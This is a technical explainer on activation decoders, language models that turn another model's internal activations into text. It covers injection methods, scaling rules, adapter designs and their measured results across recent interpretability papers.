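# Projection layers and decoders that translate model activations into text

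## What it takes for a language model to read an activation

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in part of a language model's internal state, as a vector of numbers, and writes ordinary text about what that vector encodes. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People can't read these vectors directly, but the vectors can hold information that a model's visible answers leave out. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a decoder to extract a secret word from models that hint at the word but never say it, and succeeded in about a fifth of attempts. Papers also call these decoders verbalizers, oracles or inverters, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats them as one growing family.

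A language model takes words as input, but its internal states are vectors. Most systems therefore pass the vector through a small trained function, called a projection layer or adapter, and give the model the result in place of a word.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 250,000 entries. Its first step is a lookup: it replaces each token with an embedding, a row of numbers from a table that it learned in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector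 that is already there:

x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, written h, is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, h is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by an output table, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

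### Why an activation is not a ready-made input

An activation from the middle of a model has as many numbers as one of that model's token embeddings, so the model can take it as input in place of an embedding. But a text-only model's first layer has only processed embeddings from the embedding table, each of which represents one token regardless of context. A mid-layer activation carries information from the rest of the text and a partial prediction of what comes next, and it usually differs from an embedding in both magnitude and direction.

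*Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia et al., 2026) found that the average length of token embeddings ranged from 1.03 to 80.7 across six language models. A vector of typical length for one model can therefore be almost eighty times too long or too short for another.

Rescaling a vector to the length a model expects is not enough to make it readable to that model. In the same work, Kielian and colleagues wrote the embeddings of Qwen3-4B into the input table of Gemma-3-4B, which also uses vectors of 2,560 numbers. With the vectors rescaled to the length Gemma expects, Gemma scored 49.4% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense on which guessing gives 50%. When they first passed the vectors through a linear map fitted on tokens that the two vocabularies share, the score rose to 77.5%, against 78.7% for the unmodified model. A map restricted to rotating the vectors reached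 only 53.9%, although a nearest-neighbour search on its output found the right token 98% of the time. A model may therefore make little use of a vector even when a nearest-neighbour search matches it to the right token.

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports the same pattern deeper inside a network. A trained translation layer produced vectors with an average length of 0.85, while the receiving model's own states averaged 68.7. Correcting the length still left performance far below normal.

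The problem is milder within a single model than between two models, but it remains. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the statistics of a model's activations differ more between layers that are farther apart. The same information may take a different form at layer 5 and at layer 25.

Even the final layer, the one closest to words, can be a poor match for the input. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes AI agents that pass each other final-layer states instead of text, using a linear map to bring those states closer to valid embeddings. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *LatentLens*. Their larger test model, Qwen3-8B, has separate input and output embedding tables, and a token's two vectors are on average almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.004). The linear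 map recovered the input table with a relative error of 0.92, barely better than the error of 1 from mapping everything to zero. Turning on the vector channel lowered average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 81.6% to 64.2%. Removing the map and feeding in the rescaled states directly recovered most of the loss, so a badly fitted map was worse than none. However, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model used these states or ignored them.

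Inserting an activation unchanged sometimes works, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) offers a likely reason. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the layers may share enough of a format for an activation from one layer to make sense at another. An adapter has to make up for any remaining differences in format.

### The general set-up

A researcher runs the model under study, called the target model, on some text and records the activation h at a chosen layer and position. The adapter f converts h into z = f(h), a vector of the decoder's width. The decoder may be a copy of the target model or a different model. It receives a prompt containing a placeholder token, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message". In a step called injection, the software overwrites the vector at the placeholder with z or adds z to it. When injection happens at the embedding layer, z is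 a soft token, which occupies a word's place but matches no word in the vocabulary. The decoder then generates its text y one token at a time, as usual.

text → target model → h → z = f(h) → decoder (prompt with z at the placeholder) → y

The decoder normally does not receive the original text. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), for example, it receives only a question and the soft tokens. Any correct output about the text must therefore come from z or from a good guess, and the central difficulty of the method is telling which.

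To train the system, researchers collect pairs of an activation h and a reference text y* that describes it. They then minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the decoder gives to each correct token:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(y*ₜ | prompt, z, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reference text. The last term in the condition reflects teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens at each training step instead of the ones it would have written itself. This makes training fast because the decoder doesn't have to generate any text. However, it also means the decoder can lower its loss on many tokens by using its knowledge of the language and the world instead of z. For example, once the reference text has reached "The Eiffel", a decoder can predict "Tower" without the activation.

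Researchers also choose which weights to train. Even if the whole decoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, the error signal can pass back through it to adjust f. A middle option, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small low-rank matrices added to them.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained only an adapter and left the language model frozen. They then gave the model the request "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", took an activation from the end of that prompt, and injected it into a new prompt that asked for an explanation. All five outputs named the concept behind the request, in phrases like "backpropagation in neural network training", although the request does not contain the word "backpropagation".

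### Where the method came from

The earliest readouts of this type gave single words. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's output step to it immediately, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W_U

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling and W_U is the unembedding table. The result is a ranking of likely next tokens. Belrose and colleagues found the lens unreliable on several families of models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M its top guess, in more than half the layers, was often just the token that the model had read last. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer to correct for the drift between layers:

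TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

This is already an adapter in the sense used above. Belrose and colleagues trained it to match the model's own final prediction instead of the true next word, so training did not reward it for learning information that the model lacked. Decoders trained on written descriptions lack this safeguard.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to follow predictions through the layers of four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English text, and about 80% of those guesses changed before the last layer. The information that can be read from an activation therefore depends a good deal on its depth.

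Two papers from early 2024 translated activations into sentences instead of single words. In SelfIE, Chen and colleagues did this without any training, by asking a model to summarise a message and replacing the message with an activation from the same model. They tested the method on text-based games, where the activation of an object's name should encode the object's state, such as whether a door is open. The answers recovered 60–80% of this information, about as much as a classifier trained on 100 examples.

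Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) proposed a general framework in *Patchscopes* at about the same time. A researcher chooses the source of the activation, a prompt, a position in it, a mapping f, a receiving model and a receiving layer. The logit lens is a special case in which f leaves the activation unchanged and the receiving layer is the last one. Using a prompt that asks for a description, they traced how a model's interpretation of a name changed across layers. The final token of "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain in early layers, then of the Great Depression, and only later of Alexander.

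Inserting activations into a decoder without training proved fragile. Pepper and colleagues point out that the right injection scale varies by activation and often lies in a narrow range, and that small changes can produce fluent explanations with no basis in the activation. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the method is fragile because it neither aligns the activation with the decoder's own space nor trains the decoder to extract the information in the activation.

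Work on images had already dealt with the first of these. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) trained an image encoder whose output was linearly mapped to a short series of vectors the same size as word embeddings, and placed these vectors before the text given to a frozen language model. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) froze the image encoder as well and trained only a single linear layer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) also used a linear layer in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced the LLaVA model. They computed H = W · Z, where Z holds the image features and H the soft tokens. They first trained only W, on 595,000 images with captions, and then trained W and the language model together. Its successor, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaced the matrix with a two-layer network (a multi-layer perceptron,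 or MLP) and reported better results.

*BLIP-2*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2023), introduced a heavier design called the Q-Former, a small transformer with 188 million parameters and 32 learned query vectors. The queries extract information from the image features through attention, and a linear layer converts the 32 results into soft tokens. For one common image encoder, the Q-Former compresses 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 32 vectors of 768, which forces it to select the information that matters for the text. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion*, a survey of 125 such models by An, Lee and colleagues (2025), found linear layers, MLPs and Q-Formers all in wide use.

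Karvonen and colleagues describe their aim as a language model that accepts activations as another input modality, next to text. The analogy with images is limited because people can't check a description of an activation by looking at the activation, the way they can check a caption against a photograph.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and decoders

Older tools also read activations, and they differ from a decoder mainly in the range of outputs they can produce. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and returns a score for a category fixed in advance, such as "this statement is true". It needs labelled examples for each category and cannot report anything outside those categories. A probe can be wrong because it may detect a pattern that the target model does not use, but its output cannot contain invented details.

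A sparse autoencoder breaks h into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. It is more open-ended than a probe because nobody has to choose the features beforehand. Its output is a list of numbered features with strengths. The features are named afterwards, commonly by a language model that is given texts on which each feature is active. Only the names can be made up, and a researcher can check them against the texts.

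Because a decoder can write anything, it can report a concept that no one thought to look for and explain how several concepts relate, but it can also add content that the activation doesn't encode. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that yields the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might encode all of that, or it might encode only "Mount Everest", with the decoder adding the rest because it tends to finish sentences. They propose scoring each word by how much its probability drops when the activation is absent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the layers after the injection can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the activation contained that information.

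*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) found that when a decoder has knowledge that the target model lacks, it fills in answers from that knowledge. A decoder with more capacity therefore gives richer descriptions but also has more room for error.

### The choices every system has to make

Anyone building a decoder must choose where to insert the activation and how to scale it. Pepper and colleagues replace a placeholder token's embedding with the activation before the first layer. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to the residual stream after the second layer, rescaled to match the norm of the vector already there. The form of the adapter is a separate choice, ranging from a single multiplier to a transformer that emits many soft tokens.

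Pepper and colleagues keep the decoder frozen and object that fine-tuning alters the model under study. This objection applies less to Karvonen and colleagues, who train their decoder with LoRA but always collect the training activations from the original model, so only the decoder changes. However, a fine-tuned decoder has more opportunity to learn what answers usually look like. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shares one decoder among several target models and trains a new adapter for each, which saves work but means that the decoder and the target may have learned different information.

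The builder also has to choose whether the decoder reads one activation or a whole sequence, and from one layer or several. More activations give the decoder more evidence, but also make it easier to reconstruct the original text and answer from that instead. The training data can be labels, passages to predict, or questions and answers, as in LatentQA, the approach behind Activation Oracles. The decoder can be trained to match a reference text or, as in natural language autoencoders, to write a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Evaluating the decoder requires a test that a decoder with good general knowledge but no access to the activation would fail.

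## Where an activation enters the decoder, and at what strength

The two usual ways to inject an activation are to replace the placeholder's embedding with it and to add it to the residual stream after an early layer. Each method has its own rule for the length of the injected vector, and a poor choice of length can make an otherwise well-built decoder perform poorly.

### Replacing and adding

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use replacement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the decoder a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token. The software discards that token's embedding and inserts

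z = α · h / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the norm, or length, of the activation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing h by ‖h‖ gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way, and the constant α then sets the length. Every activation therefore enters the decoder at the same length, regardless of its length in the target model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also rescales every vector to a fixed length when running released NLAs on fine-tuned versions of the target models, because activation lengths vary considerably between models, token positions and fine-tunes. Rescaling removes any information the length carried, so the decoder receives exactly the same input for activations of (3, 4) and (30, 40).

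Activation Oracles use addition. Karvonen and colleagues take a question mark as the placeholder and change the residual stream at its position after the decoder's second layer:

x′ = x + ‖x‖ · h / ‖h‖

The vector x is the one already at that position, and x′ is what the third layer receives. The activation gives up its own length and takes on the length of x, hence the name norm-matched addition. If the prompt contains several activations, each has its own placeholder and its own x. A more general version multiplies the added term by a strength s, which is 1 in the original formula:

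x′ = x + s · ‖x‖ · h / ‖h‖

Suppose x = (6, 8), which has length 10, and h = (120, −160), which has length 200. The direction of h is (0.6, −0.8). Norm-matched addition adds (6, −8) to x and gives (12, 0). At double strength it adds (12, −16) and gives (18, −8). Replacement with α = 10 gives (6, −8).

The cosine between each result and h measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (12, 0), multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the unit vector along h and adding the products gives 7.2. Dividing that by the length of (12, 0), which is 12, gives a cosine of 0.6.

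| Vector at the placeholder | Value | Length | Cosine with the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before injection | (6, 8) | 10 | −0.28 |
| Addition, strength 1 | (12, 0) | 12 | 0.60 |
| Addition, strength 2 | (18, −8) | 19.7 | 0.87 |
| Replacement, α = 10 | (6, −8) | 10 | 1.00 |

In this example, the placeholder points slightly away from the activation. If the two were at right angles, a fair first guess for unrelated vectors with thousands of entries, the cosine after addition would be s/√(1 + s²), or 0.71 at strength 1 and 0.89 at strength 2.

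Addition therefore always leaves some of the placeholder in the result. This may do little harm, because the placeholder contributes nearly the same thing to every prompt and the decoder can learn to discount it. There is still a small risk of leakage. Pepper and colleagues point out that when an activation is injected at a later layer, the earlier layers still process the original token, whose meaning could end up in the description. As a precaution, they use a reserved token with no ordinary meaning, although their own method replaces the embedding and doesn't need it.

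### The narrow range for untrained models

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) studied how explanations change with the scale α, using feature vectors from sparse autoencoders for the small open model Gemma 2B. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X", put the feature vector in place of X, and generated 32 explanations per feature at scales from 0 to 200. At low scales the explanations contradicted one another, probably because the signal was too weak for the model to pick up. At high scales they became generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". The best scale differed from feature to feature, so a user would have to read explanations at every scale to interpret a feature.

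Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the scale automatically. One candidate measure was the entropy of the first word of the answer, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few words. Entropy often dipped at scales between 30 and 50, and the dip frequently coincided with the best explanation. But entropy was usually lowest at smaller scales, sometimes at zero, where no vector is present. Another candidate was the cosine between the feature vector and the model's state at layer 16 on the last prompt token, as a sign that the feature had reached that layer. The cosine kept rising after the explanations had become generic. A weighted combination of the two measures worked better than either alone. The three explanations it ranked highest agreed with existing labels for about 54% of features, compared with 51% when all 32 explanations were counted.

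Pepper and colleagues give an example, which they say they picked for effect, of the fluent but baseless explanations that untrained insertion can produce. Given the same feature vector at three scales, an untrained model described a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects and reports an event at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. To check these descriptions, they generated short texts to match each one and found that 0%, 17% and 3% of the texts, respectively, activated the feature. With a trained adapter, the model described event listeners and callback functions in code at all three scales, and 98% to 100% of the matching texts activated the feature. All three untrained descriptions read like dictionary entries, and nothing in their wording shows that they are baseless.

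The adapter also made label accuracy less sensitive to scale. Pepper and colleagues tested a larger set of features at six scales, and more of the features received an accurate label at all six with the adapter than without it.

### Trained decoders need a minimum strength

Training the decoder can remove most of the sensitivity, at least in one setting. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to explain sparse autoencoder features. They added each feature's vector deep inside the decoder, at the same layer the feature comes from, and trained only the layers above it. They used norm-matched addition at the last four tokens of the prompt, based on the average norm of the activations there, with a default strength of 0.2.

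For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, they varied the strength and had another language model judge whether each explanation agreed with a reference label. On 1,000 test features, the results were:

| Strength s | Agreement with reference label |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% |
| 0.10 | 50.6% |
| 0.20 | 52.3% |
| 0.30 | 52.8% |
| 0.60 | 53.6% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% |

The same model without fine-tuning reached 1.6%. Agreement is nearly constant at strengths of 0.1 and above, even though at 0.1 the cosine between the resulting state and the feature vector is only about 0.1 (again assuming the original state is at a right angle to the feature vector). A trained decoder can evidently pick out a vector that makes up a small part of its input.

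Meng and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each row of the table and tested it at the strength used in training. The results therefore show that training can adapt a decoder to almost any strength above a minimum, but not that a trained decoder is robust to a change in strength. Each row also comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

Meng and colleagues also compared addition with interpolation, which shrinks the existing vector as it brings in the new one:

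x′ = (1 − s) · x + s · ‖x‖ · h / ‖h‖

At strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, interpolation scored between 51.2% and 53.1% on the same features, and addition scored between 50.6% and 52.8%. Interpolation replaces the original vector completely at s = 1, but the comparison stopped at 0.3, where interpolation keeps most of the original vector.

### How NLAs set the scale

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their decoder "meaningfully sensitive" to α, and they calibrate it before the main training starts. For each candidate value they fine-tune the decoder twice, once on activations with their correct text summaries and once with the summaries randomly reassigned. They then compare the final losses:

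gap(α) = loss with randomised summaries − loss with correct summaries

With randomised summaries, the activation doesn't help predict the text, so the decoder can only learn what summaries generally look like. It can learn the same from the correct summaries, so any further drop in loss has to come from the activation. The gap between the two losses therefore estimates how much information gets from the vector into the text, and the best α is the one with the largest gap. If the loss were 2.1 with randomised summaries and 1.6 with correct ones, the activation would raise the probability of the correct token by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, on average.

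This is a better guide than the loss on correct summaries alone, which a decoder can lower considerably through style and common phrases. It is still imperfect, because a long injected vector can shift the loss considerably before any training, which makes scales harder to compare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also did not retune α for the later reinforcement learning stage, so the value that suits fine-tuning may not be best for the finished system.

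The best values were fairly stable across open models, and the resulting rule of thumb was to set α, the length of the injected vector, to roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer under study, measured over a large body of text. Extreme values barely affect a percentile, which matters for a model like Gemma-3-27B, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw rare activations far longer than the rest. They regard the fixed constant as a stopgap and weakly recommend replacing it with a learned affine map.

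Activation Oracles uses norm matching, which scales an activation to the usual length at the point where it enters the decoder. The NLA rule instead scales it to roughly the usual length at the layer it came from. In the open models, this is substantially longer than a typical token embedding, which is what the decoder's first layer normally receives.

### Evidence on early layers and replacement

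Karvonen and colleagues began with replacement, as in the earlier LatentQA work, but abandoned it because the length of the activations grew uncontrollably during training. It increased 20-fold with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. The growth at the second layer appeared in all the open models they tested. Norm-matched addition solved the problem, but it changed both the operator and the rule for the length, so the cause may have been the uncontrolled length rather than replacement itself. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed Anthropic model, supports this explanation, because it replaces the vector at the earlier position with an activation of fixed length and trained successfully. However, it also differs in other ways, including that all of its weights were trainable instead of only a LoRA.

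They found no significant difference in training loss between injecting after the first layer and after the second for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the second layer gave about 10% lower loss, and injecting after the first gave 1–11% lower scores on three evaluation tasks. They ran these evaluations only on Llama. Neither position is the embedding layer, where NLAs inject the activation.

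*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a project from the MATS research training programme, provides the most direct comparison with the NLA method. On Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the embedding as NLA does performed significantly worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer. The researchers say they have no formal ablation (a controlled experiment that changes one thing at a time) for this, and they give no figures. The two methods differ in operator, position and length at once. The strength sweep they describe also started from the additive formula, so a badly chosen α could account for some of the gap.

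In that sweep, doubling the strength of the addition improved overall performance only slightly but raised the hallucination score from 79% to 85%. Higher is better on this score, which averages four tests of whether the oracle invents details or gets basic facts wrong.

The gain at strength 2 seems inconsistent with the flat results of Meng and colleagues, but they didn't test strengths above 1. They also inject each vector at the layer it came from, whereas the oracle receives mid-layer activations after its second layer. A higher strength might help only when a vector must pass through many layers before the decoder can use it.

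The main designs differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to credit any one choice:

| System | Operator | Position | Length of injected vector | Training of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | Replace | Embedding | Fixed, near the 75th percentile at the source layer | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| Activation Oracle, open models | Add | After second layer | Same as the vector already there | LoRA |
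| Activation Oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Replace | After first layer | Fixed constant | All weights |
| SAEVerbalizer | Add | The feature's own layer | 0.2 times the average length there | Layers above the injection |

### Why more strength might help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a long vector passes through the decoder's early layers relatively unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use a mid-layer activation, though they stress that they haven't studied the mechanism carefully. This is plausible because in most current models each layer rescales its input before processing it, so the size of what the layer adds does not grow with the length of the vector. Suppose ten layers each add an update of length 10, all at right angles to the injected vector and to one another. The cosine between the injected vector and the final state would be 0.95 for an injected vector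 of length 100, compared with 0.30 for one of length 10.

Bauer and colleagues also suggest that a stronger injection could offset language models' tendency to spread weight fairly evenly over the tokens in a prompt. A single token rarely has to carry the content of a whole answer, as the activation does here. But length by itself makes no difference to attention at the next layer, because attention only receives the rescaled vector. Strength can still matter there by changing the vector's direction, since doubling it leaves a smaller share of the placeholder in the mix. The improvement may therefore come only from diluting the placeholder.

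Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. In one, researchers would replace the vector after the second layer with the same activation scaled to different lengths. Only the length would vary, so any improvement with length would favour the idea that long vectors survive the early layers better. In the other, they would add the activation at different strengths and then rescale every result to the same length. Any improvement with strength would point to dilution. They could also measure directly how well the vector survives by computing its cosine with the decoder's state at each later layer.

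### Why later injection might help

Bauer and colleagues suggest that injecting at the second layer works better because the format of activations changes sharply at the start of the network. The first residual stream state has very low cosine similarity with the states at other layers, while later neighbouring layers resemble each other. An activation injected after this change would be close to the right format. Karvonen and colleagues suggested a similar explanation specific to LoRA fine-tuning, which may work better with a foreign vector once the early transformation is over. If so, a decoder whose weights are all trained should have less trouble with early injection, which fits the Claude Haiku 3.5 version.

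Other results suggest that the position matters less. Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the vector at layer 2 in their untrained model, and report that layer 0 and the input embedding work as well. The test that found no difference for Qwen3-8B also looks like evidence against the format explanation, and it used the same model on which Bauer and colleagues saw replacement fail. It isn't conclusive, because both positions in that test may lie after the sharp change.

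Some systems inject an activation at the layer it came from, which best matches its format. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles built on Qwen3-8B that take activations from layer 18 and add them at the oracle's own layer 18, halfway up the network. This leaves fewer layers to turn the vector into an answer than earlier injection would. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, each with 12,000 training examples, agreement for the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53. They consider having fewer layers left a likely cause, but the features also came from a different sparse autoencoder at each layer and may have been harder to explain.

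To separate the effect of position from the other factors, researchers would have to take activations from one fixed layer and inject them at the embedding, after each of the first few layers, and at the layer they came from. They would have to test both operators at each position, tune the strength separately for every combination, and repeat the runs with LoRA and with all weights trainable. If the format explanation is right, performance should jump between the embedding and the first layer or two with either operator. If the difficulty lies with LoRA, the jump should shrink or disappear when all the weights are trainable.

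## Learned maps from one activation to one input position

A fixed multiplier corrects an activation's length without changing its direction. A learned adapter can also shift, rotate and stretch the activation to suit the decoder. Pepper and colleagues compared six forms of adapter, from no change to a full matrix. They kept the decoder frozen, so any difference in the output comes from the adapter.

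Their decoder is the target model itself, which is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most experiments. The prompt contains a request for the meaning of the placeholder, followed by an opening quotation mark that starts the answer. Each reference label ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker.

The training vectors are sparse autoencoder features and topic vectors. The features come from two public collections, Llama Scope and Goodfire, and have machine-written labels. To make the topic vectors, Pepper and colleagues ran a prompt such as "Tell me about factorials" for each of 49,637 Wikipedia article titles, took the activation at layer 19, and subtracted the average over all topics. Anthropic's Claude wrote 6 to 20 descriptions of each topic. All vectors have length 1 during training.

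### Formulas, sizes and losses

In the table, α is a single learned number, b is a learned bias vector, and d = 4,096 is the width of the model. W is a d × d matrix, and U and V are narrow matrices with d rows and r columns. The losses are averages per label token on examples held out of training, and lower is better.

| Adapter | f(h) | Parameters | Loss, Llama Scope | Loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
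| Identity | h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale | αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 1 + 4,096 = 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 4 | αh + UVᵀh + b | 4,097 + 2 × 4,096 × 4 = 36,865 | 1.694 | 1.293 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 64 | αh + UVᵀh + b | 4,097 + 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 528,385 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Low-rank only, r = 4 | UVᵀh + b | 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 4 = 36,864 | 2.002 | 1.811 |
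| Low-rank only, r = 64 | UVᵀh + b | 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 528,384 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
| Full-rank affine | Wh + b | 4,096² + 4,096 = 16,781,312 | 1.743 | 1.160 |

A scalar affine adapter multiplies every activation by the same factor and adds the same vector. The low-rank term treats some directions differently. Vᵀh reduces the activation to r weighted sums, and U maps those r numbers back to a full-width vector. If the adapter has only the low-rank term, the decoder receives only the information about the activation contained in those r numbers. Adding αh also gives the decoder the rest of the activation.

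### The bias vector's share of the gain

On Llama Scope, adding the bias to the scale-only adapter lowers the loss from 4.543 to 1.787. The best adapter lowers it from 4.834 to 1.619 in total, so the bias accounts for

(4.543 − 1.787) / (4.834 − 1.619) = 2.756 / 3.215 ≈ 0.86

of the gain, which Pepper and colleagues give as roughly 85%. The same calculation for the Wikipedia topics gives 80%. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rises from 1.1% to 16.7% with the bias, and then to 19.8% with the low-rank term.

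The bias is the same for every activation, so by itself it contains no information about any particular one. It can still lower the loss a great deal, because the labels are all short phrases in a certain style and end with the same two tokens. An untrained model tends to answer the prompt with a dictionary definition and then keep writing, and both raise the loss. A constant vector can correct both, as a better-worded prompt would.

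The low-rank results show that the loss depends little on the activation. At r = 4, the low-rank adapter passes on only four numbers about each activation, yet it achieves 88% of the best gain. Adding αh, and with it the rest of the activation, lowers the loss further, from 2.002 to 1.694, which is about a ninth of the earlier drop. An adapter that outputs only b, whatever the activation, would give the cleanest comparison. Pepper and colleagues report no such run, so the exact split between learning the style of the labels and reading the activation is unknown.

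Accuracy on the Wikipedia topics gives better evidence that the decoder reads the activation. Pepper and colleagues use each description as a search query over all the topics and measure recall@1, which is how often the correct topic comes first. An adapter that ignored the activation would produce the same description every time and could be right for only one topic. Untrained insertion, with the best of six scales for each vector, scored 1.3%, while the scalar affine adapter scored 79.4% under the same rules. Since the baseline's scale was already chosen for each vector, nearly all of this improvement must come from the bias. The bias therefore helps the decoder use the activation, which the fall in loss could not have established.

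### What the bias contains

When the input is a vector of zeros, every adapter with a bias outputs only the bias b, so the decoder writes text without any information from an activation. With an adapter trained on Llama Scope, the most likely output was "references to specific locations and their characteristics". The Goodfire adapter gave "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Both outputs are typical of the labels those adapters were trained on. The Wikipedia adapter gave "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", a specific description of Tchaikovsky.

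Pepper and colleagues also trained a scalar affine adapter on Goodfire labels in capital letters, then varied the injection scale, which changes the length of the activation relative to the fixed bias. At scale 0.5, every description was in capitals, but 12.6% of the texts written to match the descriptions activated the right feature. At scale 2.1, 80% of the descriptions were in capitals and this hit rate peaked at 42.8%. At scale 5.5, 1.4% were in capitals and the hit rate fell to 24.6%.

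The event-listener feature that Pepper and colleagues tested at three scales illustrates the change. At scale 0.5, the output was a generic line in capitals about the assistant explaining a new concept. At 1.3 it was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and at 5.5 it was a lower-case remark about a preposition. The bias supplies the format and a default subject, and the activation must be strong enough to replace that subject without overwhelming the bias. Pepper and colleagues describe the bias as a prior over interpretations, which fits these results.

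It is less clear whether b works as an instruction or as a correction to the activation's position in the decoder's input space. A single scalar affine adapter trained on features from all 32 layers had a slightly higher hit rate than 32 adapters trained on one layer each (65.7% vs. 64.7%). Activations from different layers would probably need different corrections, so this result is some evidence that b is an instruction. But a single correction could also be enough if the layers already share a format. Researchers could test this by putting b at its own position, next to the unshifted activation. If b is an instruction, it should work about as well there.

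### Why a full matrix overfits on features but not on topics

On Llama Scope, the full-rank adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on its training examples but 1.743 on validation examples, so it had memorised much of the training set. Stopping earlier would still have left it behind scalar affine plus low-rank, because its validation loss was already 1.691 after one pass through the data, compared with 1.661 for that adapter. Pepper and colleagues say that it overfit "catastrophically", which fits the size of the gap but overstates how poor the result was, since its validation loss was still lower than that of the plain scalar affine adapter.

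A matrix can memorise because it can act as a lookup table. Suppose the training vectors v₁, v₂, … have length 1, and each works best with its own target vector t₁, t₂, … in the decoder's input space. The matrix

W = Σ tᵢvᵢᵀ

turns the training vector vⱼ into

Wvⱼ = tⱼ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) tᵢ, summed over all i other than j

If the training vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, the products vᵢ · vⱼ are small and the map sends each vector almost exactly to its own target. It returns almost nothing useful for a new vector at right angles to all of them. Sparse autoencoder features are close to this case because they spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions. There are far more features than dimensions, so the map can't return every target exactly, but it can come close enough to lower the training loss.

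The topic vectors are much more crowded, with tens of thousands of topics sharing about 200 dimensions that contain over 90% of their variance. A change to W that helps one topic therefore also affects many others. If the vectors lay entirely within 200 dimensions, the matrix would have only 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 effective parameters, out of nearly 17 million. It therefore has to learn regularities that hold across topics, and those carry over to new ones. On Wikipedia, the matrix has the lowest loss of any adapter, and its recall@1 is 93.7%, compared with 79.4% for scalar affine.

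Each topic also has about 17 descriptions, whereas each feature has one label, and more varied labels could discourage memorisation. Pepper and colleagues tested this by cutting each topic to one label and giving each Goodfire feature six. The full-rank adapter's validation loss kept falling throughout training on the topics, but on the features it started to rise about a third of the way through the first pass, so the number of labels is not the cause.

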